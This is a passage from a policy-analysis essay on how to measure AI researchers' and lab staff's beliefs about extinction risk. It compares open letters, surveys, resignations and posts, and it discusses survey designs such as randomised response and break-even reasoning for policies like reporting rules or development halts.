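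Not all the signatories are practitioners. The list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, as well as chief scientists and research engineers, so it would be wrong to divide all 533 Anthropic signatures by the number of technical staff. An analyst could classify the job titles, but many entries give only a company, and the anonymous ones never give a title.

The signatures alone can't show whether Anthropic's staff are more worried than OpenAI's, because the companies differ in how many technical staff they have, how widely the letter circulated and how comfortable people felt about signing. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Employees of either company who signed were agreeing with their employer, so their signatures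 are weaker evidence of conviction than if the company had opposed the letter.

### What the signatories agreed to

The minimum applies only to the text that people signed. The signers asked the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Stan points out, they did not ask anyone to pause or slow AI now. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow development. Anyone using that article to estimate support for a slowdown would attribute to all 1,134 signers a position that some had carefully avoided.

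The text before the request does express the belief that there is a "real risk" of AI capabilities rapidly accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. But it doesn't say how large that risk is, and losing the ability to understand or control a system wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction.

Seventy signatories explained themselves in public comments, and their reasons differ so much that a survey would probably put them in several categories:

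| Signatory | View expressed in the comment |
|---|---|
| David Clyde, OpenAI | Afraid of every path he sees that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future |
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | People may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | Governments need to regulate frontier AI now, with binding rules |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The US should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
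| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so any attempt should be planned in advance |

Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he distrusts what governments might do with such powerful technology. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing means. These comments reveal disagreements that are not visible in the shared text. Only about 6% of signatories left a comment, however, so the comments can't establish how common each position is among them.

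A more demanding text would have attracted fewer signatures but revealed more about each signatory. The organisers could also have asked people to tick separate boxes for developing the tools, using them now, and stopping AI development altogether. The total for each box would have been a lower bound on support for that policy, and journalists would have been less likely to confuse the policies.

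### The extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published the best-known earlier statement, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

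That sentence gives no probability, and even a low one would be enough to justify signing. A 0.1% chance of extinction in a world of 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths. Someone with that estimate could reasonably sign even if it differed from Nanda's by a factor of 100. The sentence also proposes no policy, so people who wanted an immediate halt could sign alongside people running AI companies.

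The 2023 list doesn't allow even a rough lower bound for practitioners, because its signatories included philosophers, legal scholars, economists and physicists as well as AI scientists, and no single staff or membership list contained them all. The 2026 letter is easier to interpret because it came from employees of particular companies.

Reading the two lists as a trend would also be wrong. Someone could have signed in 2023 because they feared extinction while thinking that governments should stay out of AI development, and someone who thought extinction absurd could have signed in 2026 because they worried about cyberattacks or jobs. Amodei signed both statements, but we can't infer from his signatures whether his estimate of the risk rose or fell in between.

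Changes in a company's staff can easily be mistaken for changes in its employees' opinions, as Meta's case shows. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a 2023 announcement on the EA Forum, noted that Meta executives were missing from the signatories. In 2026 Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But Zhao worked at OpenAI in 2023, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. The difference between the lists is therefore little evidence of whether anyone at Meta became more worried. Finding out would require surveying the same people over time.

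### Pressure to stay quiet and pressure to speak

The text published with the 2023 statement gave another reason for it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the organisers as saying that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about AI's most severe risks. They hoped a short statement would help people speak openly. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for this problem.

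When people wait for one another, small differences can produce very different levels of public concern. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example. It works the same way for ten colleagues who all privately give extinction a 10% chance:

1. One of them will post about it whatever anyone else does.
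2. Another will post once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine.
3. Each post persuades the next person to speak, and eventually all ten have posted.
4. Now suppose the person who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead. The first person posts, nobody else has seen enough posts to join in, and the other nine stay silent.

All ten researchers hold the same belief in both cases, but an observer who counted posts would find ten worried people in one company and one in the other. A sudden wave of posts can therefore reveal beliefs that people already had, and the silence before it is poor evidence that they were unworried.

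Zeteo suggested that researchers had been holding in their fears before the September posts. That may be true of some, but at least four of them (Coxon, Hubinger, Nanda and Wolfe) had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier. Wolfe had also added a long comment saying that many experts thought an intelligence explosion was plausible within two years. The main changes in September may have been a larger audience and a willingness to use the word "extinction".

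Employers can discourage staff from speaking publicly, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher for breaking its rules on confidential information, and the researcher replies that the real reason was speaking openly about risk. Outsiders may be unable to establish which account is right, but someone measuring beliefs doesn't have to, because the remaining staff will respond to what they think could happen to them. Even if the company acted only to protect its secrets, an employee who isn't sure what its rules forbid may decide to post nothing. If staff then gave fewer warnings, the reason could be a greater fear of losing their jobs, so the drop wouldn't show that they had become less afraid of AI.

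Employees who own shares in the company and expect a stock market listing to make them rich have a reason not to frighten investors or regulators. Concern for their careers can also keep employees quiet. The Jerusalem Post reported on videos that the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research collected in September, in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that the companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

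Other pressures encourage people to sound more worried than they are. An employee whose friends all work on AI safety may lose standing for saying the danger is small. Someone who issues a dramatic warning can gain followers and television interviews within a day, as Coxon did. Organisations also choose whose accounts to present. Palisade's project was an attempt by worried people to reach the public, so a colleague who thought the risk was tiny had no obvious place in it.

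These pressures act on different people, so they don't simply cancel out, and they may make both ends of the range of opinion look unusual. A researcher on a product team may hide a 10% estimate, while one on a safety team may hide a 0.1% estimate. Judging by their posts, the two groups would then seem to disagree more than they do.

On the July list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, 24% chose to stay anonymous, which hints that speaking under one's own name is uncomfortable. Some may have feared their managers, but many of the anonymous signatories worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, which supported the letter. They may have wanted to avoid online harassment or questions from a future employer. An anonymous option makes the lower bound more accurate because it lets such people be counted, but outsiders can't check the anonymous entries.

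### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some people suspect that Hubinger's post was marketing, partly because it came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios. They argue that investors who believe a company's technology could end the world may also believe it could take over much of the economy.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo's writers asked whether they would really do so once the listing made them rich. The question is fair, because people who make such a promise have not yet given anything up, as they would by resigning.

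Economists call an act like resigning from a well-paid job a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence developed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A signal separates sincere people from pretenders when it costs more than a pretender would gain from it but less than it is worth to a sincere person. Suppose leaving a job costs $1 million. Someone who wants only publicity worth $200,000 stays, while someone who would pay $2 million to stop contributing to a disaster leaves. If the publicity were worth $3 million, both would leave, and we would learn little from the resignation.

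Working at Anthropic is lucrative. EconoTimes reported personnel expenses of $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026. Even divided by the 5,300 employees it had in September, that is about $595,000 per person for six months. Coxon's own pay may have been very different, he may keep shares he had already earned, and another AI company would probably hire him. But he accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, so going back to similar work would be awkward. His resignation will cost him more the longer he stays out of the industry.

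His resignation is therefore good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not good evidence of how many people agree with him. We would expect one resignation a year if 50 employees shared his view and 2% of them quit over it each year, but also if 2,500 shared it and 0.04% quit. To tell these cases apart, we would have to ask the people who stayed whether they share his view.

Employees who stay can be very worried too. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and still works at Anthropic, which he believes is trying its best. He and Coxon may disagree less about the danger than about whether an employee can reduce it from inside the company. If people who share Hubinger's view tend to stay, a count of resignations will miss many of the most worried researchers.

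Hubinger did not lose his salary over his post, but parts of the post are hard to explain as advertising. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. Companies seldom want the head of a safety team to tell investors that. Marketing is a better explanation for vague claims about a product's immense power than for a specific admission of failure. It is an even weaker explanation for former employees such as Turner, unless they kept enough shares to profit from the publicity.

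Executives' warnings are harder to judge, because their companies can gain from the policies they recommend. Amodei published an essay in September calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models that month. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who took part in Palisade's project, said that their version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot". The releases don't prove that the warnings were insincere, because an executive can believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to go first.

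Anthropic also planned to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of what the company believes, because a company can be sued for leaving an important risk out of such a document, and its lawyers would want the warning there even if they thought the chance was tiny. A delayed product is stronger evidence, because the company loses sales. OpenAI said in late September that it had held back a more powerful model. To know whether fear was the reason, outsiders would need to see what its staff wrote to one another before the decision.

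## Choosing a measure for a policy decision

Policymakers do better to start with the decision they face than to ask what AI experts think, which will probably get them whichever figure an adviser finds first. Suppose a government will set up a confidential channel for staff at AI companies if at least 5% of them have a safety concern they wouldn't raise with a manager. It then needs an estimate of that share just precise enough to show whether it reaches 5%. ESPAI's median estimate of extinction risk and the view count of a resignation post don't measure that share.

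Officials can work through five steps:

1. Write down the decision and the answer that would change it.
2. Decide whether the question is about practitioners or about AI. Test results or forecasters with good records may be better guides to what AI will soon be able to do.
3. Pick the measure that fits the question.
4. Ask whether that measure's main error could change the decision.
5. If it could, add a measure whose error probably runs the other way.

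| Question | Measure | Main error | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How are views spread across the profession? | Survey with a sampling frame | Views affect who answers | More likely to overstate concern than to understate it |
| What do people with access to unreleased systems think? | Anonymous survey of lab staff | Staff fear that someone will identify them | Understates whichever views are unwelcome at that company |
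| Are views shifting? | Panel | Members study the subject more than their colleagues do | May show a shift before it reaches the wider field |
| What reasons are in play? | Interviews and forums | Readers take common arguments for common beliefs | Overstates the views of people who write a lot |
| How many will back a given text? | Signatures | Many supporters never sign | Understates support for the text, but readers often overstate support for anything stronger |
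| What needs looking into now? | Posts and resignations | People choose to speak, and platforms choose what spreads | Overstates how common dramatic views are |

An error in a known direction, such as an undercount, can be harmless. At least 10% of Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If a government wanted to know whether at least one in 20 of them would back that text, the signatures would be enough. It would need an anonymous survey to find out whether most of them would.

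The measure for the first row should show the spread of opinion, which a median hides. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, while 21% were simply positive. An official explaining a new safety rule to the profession would learn more from those two figures than from any average.

### How officials have used the evidence

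More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026). The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the report series, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser.

In the report, Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on how likely people are to lose control of AI "varies greatly", but they give no overall figure. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. This helps a minister understand why experts disagree, but not whether those who find such scenarios implausible are a tenth of the field or most of it. Including ESPAI's distribution of answers, with the survey's date and response rate, would have helped.

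The treatment of automated AI research shows more clearly how much the answer depends on who is asked, because it gives separate figures for two groups. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

Bengio and colleagues also describe four scenarios for 2030, from stalled progress to AI that matches people at cognitive work, and call all four plausible. The scenarios help an official who wants a plan that works in all of them, but not one who must commit most of a budget to a single scenario. Such reports also go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete 30-minute software tasks 80% of the time, and that it would manage hours-long projects by 2027–2028 if the trend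 continued, but METR published its 3.1-hour result in May.

Legislators have relied more on quotations. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted in March, would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and the environment. Its findings list ten prominent people and give the personal wealth of five. Only Geoffrey Hinton's entry includes a probability of extinction, 10% to 20%. Mark Zuckerberg's entry describes a data centre he is building but doesn't state any belief. The findings also cite the more than 1,000 signatories of the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause training their largest models for at least six months.

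These quotations support the claim that leading figures have warned of catastrophe, but they are much weaker support for the moratorium. According to the bill, Demis Hassabis would back a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. The moratorium would begin as soon as the bill became law, whatever other countries did, though the bill would put pressure on them by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The findings cite no survey with a sampling frame. Including one would have made the evidence more mixed, since slightly more ESPAI respondents in 2023 wanted faster AI progress than wanted slower progress.

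On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later. Common Dreams reported that Sanders then cited warnings from AI company staff as evidence that the government had to act, writing that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future.

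Posts by AI staff are a reasonable basis for demanding an investigation or calling the people who wrote them to testify, but they don't show that AI staff want a permanent ban. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, wrote that no single company or country could solve the problem, which is compatible with many policies. Common Dreams also reported a poll in which 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the proposal. The poll is useful evidence about voters, but its question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so it can't show how many wanted both.

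### A brief for a minister

Suppose a minister's brief contains three figures: ESPAI's 5% median, the 3% of researchers in the UCL survey who named existential risk, and a 10% chance of extinction from a viral post. The 3% is a share of answers rather than a probability, so it would be meaningless to say that experts put the risk between 3% and 10%, or to average the three figures.

The brief could defend these sentences:

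In October 2023, the median AI author who answered a large survey gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Estimates varied widely, and only 15% of those invited took part. In mid-2024, researchers in another survey were asked what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. That figure doesn't measure how likely they thought it was. In September 2026, a few staff at leading AI companies publicly put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, but nobody has measured how many of their colleagues agree.

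If there is room for only one sentence, it should be the first, because it reports what a large group said when asked for a probability. The three figures give a minister enough reason to have officials study the risk, but not enough to choose between a licensing scheme and a halt, because none of them shows what either policy would achieve.

### Checking a reported figure

An adviser can check most figures in a few minutes if the survey team has published its methods.

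| Check | What to find out | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Which list the names came from, and who is missing from it | "AI researchers" who are really guests at one event |
| Dates | When people answered | A 2022 forecast in a 2026 article |
| Response rate | How many people the team invited, and what it counted as a response | The UCL survey's rate, which can be 7.6% or 4.3% |
| Wording | The exact question, the answer options and what came before | A share of votes reported as a probability |
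| Aggregation | Whether the figure is a median, a mean or a share of people | ESPAI's extinction figure, which can be 5% or 16% |
| Funder | Who paid, and who chose the questions | A topic that suits the sponsor |

The wording check matters a great deal for "catastrophe", because surveys define the word very differently. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, a catastrophe had to kill over 800 million people. LEAP classed an event that caused $100 billion in losses or killed 50 people as a "major harm event", a much milder category. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050.

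The Delphi figure applies to single risks over five years, while LEAP's covers the whole period to 2100 and assumes rapid progress. A journalist could nevertheless summarize either study as "experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues add that small changes to their severity scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

Funding is harder to judge. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis. The record for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) shows that UK Research and Innovation, a public body, funded the UCL survey. In response to suspicions about ESPAI, AI Impacts says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find and that it therefore has little reason to please anyone.

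That is a fair reply to the charge of distorting results, but sponsors and host organisations probably influence a survey's questions more than its results. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk, and that ESPAI includes questions about extinction. Their own survey was part of a project called Public Voices in AI. They asked researchers about the role of the public, and the findings led them to recommend more public dialogue. Both teams could have reported every answer honestly and still produced headlines that suited their interests.

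### Better instruments and their costs

One good improvement would be a much smaller survey. A team could draw 400 names at random from an author list, ask only three questions, and keep phoning, writing and offering money until 280 people (70%) had answered. Suppose 40% of them gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Whatever the other 120 thought, the share among all 400 would lie between 28% and 58%, a much narrower range than ESPAI's response rate allows. Chance error would widen that range by about six percentage points at each end.

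If payments and staff time came to $400 per respondent, this survey of 280 people would cost $112,000, slightly more than AI Impacts says it spent on rewards. The sample would be too small for reliable comparisons between countries or types of employer.

The main burden of a panel is the time its members spend answering surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median completion time of 44 minutes. At that rate, 339 experts would spend about 250 hours on each monthly survey, or 3,000 hours a year. A government that only wants to know whether views are shifting could ask a panel five questions twice a year, which would also give members less reason to drop out.

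Negotiators would benefit most from a joint survey of researchers in the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that governments signing a treaty would treat AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. It justifies this partly by claiming that a plurality of leading AI figures from both countries signed the 2023 extinction statement. But the statement can't establish a plurality, because nobody has a list of leading figures to compare with the signatures.

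A university in each country could use matched lists to invite researchers there in their own language. The teams should ask for numbers, because words such as "likely" may imply different probabilities in Chinese and English. A separate translator should translate the Chinese questions back into English to catch changes in meaning. With 400 answers from each country, a difference of up to seven percentage points between the countries could be due to chance.

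At $400 per answer, the survey would cost $320,000, but agreeing on how to share and publish the results might be harder than finding the money. The universities might need official permission to share individual answers across the border, or might have to exchange only totals. They should also commit to a publication date before seeing any results, so that neither side can quietly withhold an awkward one.

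Lab staff need stronger protection than a promise of anonymity. A method called randomised response gives it to them by making each individual answer ambiguous. Suppose 500 employees each toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully whether they think their company is taking unacceptable risks, and those who get tails say yes whatever they think. If 30% hold that view, the expected result is:

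| Answer | Heads (truthful) | Tails (always yes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 250 | 325 |
| No | 175 | 0 | 175 |

The survey team sees only that 325 people, or 65%, said yes. It knows that about half of all 500 said yes because of the coin, so it can recover the true share:

true share = (share who said yes − 0.5) / 0.5 = (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 30%

An employer who saw the responses could not tell which "yes" answers were sincere. Only 46% of the people who said yes would hold the view.

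This protection makes the estimate less precise. If all 500 had answered directly and honestly, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. With the coin, the share who say yes has a similar standard error, √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500), but estimating the true share requires dividing by 0.5, which doubles the error to about 4 points. To reduce it to 2 points, the team would need nearly 2,200 people, which is more technical staff than some labs employ.

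This version protects only people who say yes, because anyone who says no reveals that they don't hold the view. That is a problem if dismissing the danger is also unpopular, as it may be on a safety team. To fix this, the team can have people who get tails toss the coin again and say yes for heads or no for tails. Both answers are then ambiguous, and the standard error rises only slightly, to 4.4 points.

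Some people will refuse to say yes to something they don't believe. If one in ten of those who should say yes because of the coin say no, the 30% comes out as 20%. The team can test for this by using the same method for a harmless question where the true proportion is known, such as whether people were born in January. Respondents should also use their own coins, since staff might suspect that an online coin toss is being recorded. Randomised response doesn't help with people who ignore the invitation, so an outside body would still have to work hard for a high response rate.

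### Whether policy should weigh these forecasts at all

O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as oracles, and their objection would apply even to a perfect survey. They also say policymakers should be sceptical of risk assessments from anyone with a financial or political stake, and should work with researchers on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

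The warning about oracles is sound, but it weakens the team's recommendation. If researchers can't judge how likely extinction is, the small number who name it as their main worry is a poor guide to how much attention it deserves.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability can't provide one unless it is based on evidence or theory. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, and astronomers can combine physics with records of smaller impacts to estimate the danger from asteroids. AI extinction has no comparable past events and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

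Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero. Participants were paid to argue for months, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' guesses.

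Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record can help. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that showing reliably which one is better under a common scoring rule would take about 100 million forecasts. This is weaker evidence against using track records than it seems, because a tester could look at the low forecasts alone. If someone gave 100 unrelated events a 5% chance each and none happened, we would have good reason to think they overestimate the chance of rare events, since that result would have only a 0.6% chance if their estimates were right. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skill at forecasting bank failures or elections may not carry over to AI.

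AI Impacts argues that governments should listen to researchers' guesses, because a government that ignores them will act on somebody else's. It does not want governments to act on the exact numbers, though, and says that the better response is often to do more dedicated analysis urgently. There is also a precedent for taking unproven probabilities seriously. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. That figure could not have been derived from past cases, since superpowers had never fought a nuclear war. Finke argues that strong beliefs about the danger nevertheless helped persuade countries to accept intrusive nuclear inspections.

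How much the dispute matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of $1,000 trillion, or roughly nine years of world output. A policy is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above a break-even point:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

| Invented policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
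| Companies report dangerous incidents | $50 million | 1% | 0.0005% |
| A long halt to frontier AI development | $10 trillion | 50% | 2% |

The reporting rule is worth its cost at the median of either group in the tournament, so a government doesn't need to know which group is right. The halt is worth its cost at the AI experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A survey of researchers is too weak to settle a decision that expensive. The value placed on the loss matters just as much. If it were ten times higher, the halt would break even at 0.2%, below both medians. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who treats extinction as an almost infinite loss can justify nearly any policy with a tiny probability.

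They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, as the reporting rule might. One reader of their essay replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a good point, because a policy that works well only if the risk is low depends on the worried researchers being wrong.

The calculation also needs the share of the risk that a policy would remove, which few surveys measure. Saeri and colleagues came close. Their specialists gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but only five if governments and companies took practical precautions. LEAP's estimates for slow and rapid progress are less suitable. The estimated risk by 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress, but a government might not remove four-fifths of it by slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology had reached its limits, which could be safer than a legal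 limit that some developers secretly break.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. Practitioners' forecasts deserve more weight on those subjects, provided that officials check the track record and correct for any consistent error. LEAP's experts, for example, have tended to underestimate the pace of progress.

Experts would have the most power under a treaty that Finke considers, which would limit the computing power used to train AI until a council of experts agreed that it was safe to raise the limit. Finke doubts that governments would accept this if the council's job were to estimate the chance of extinction. Governments might weigh unemployment and rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious. Companies that wanted the limit raised would also have a strong incentive to influence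 the council. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge whether researchers have solved safety problems named in advance. Governments could then ask their own scientists to check the solutions, which they can't do with a forecast of extinction.
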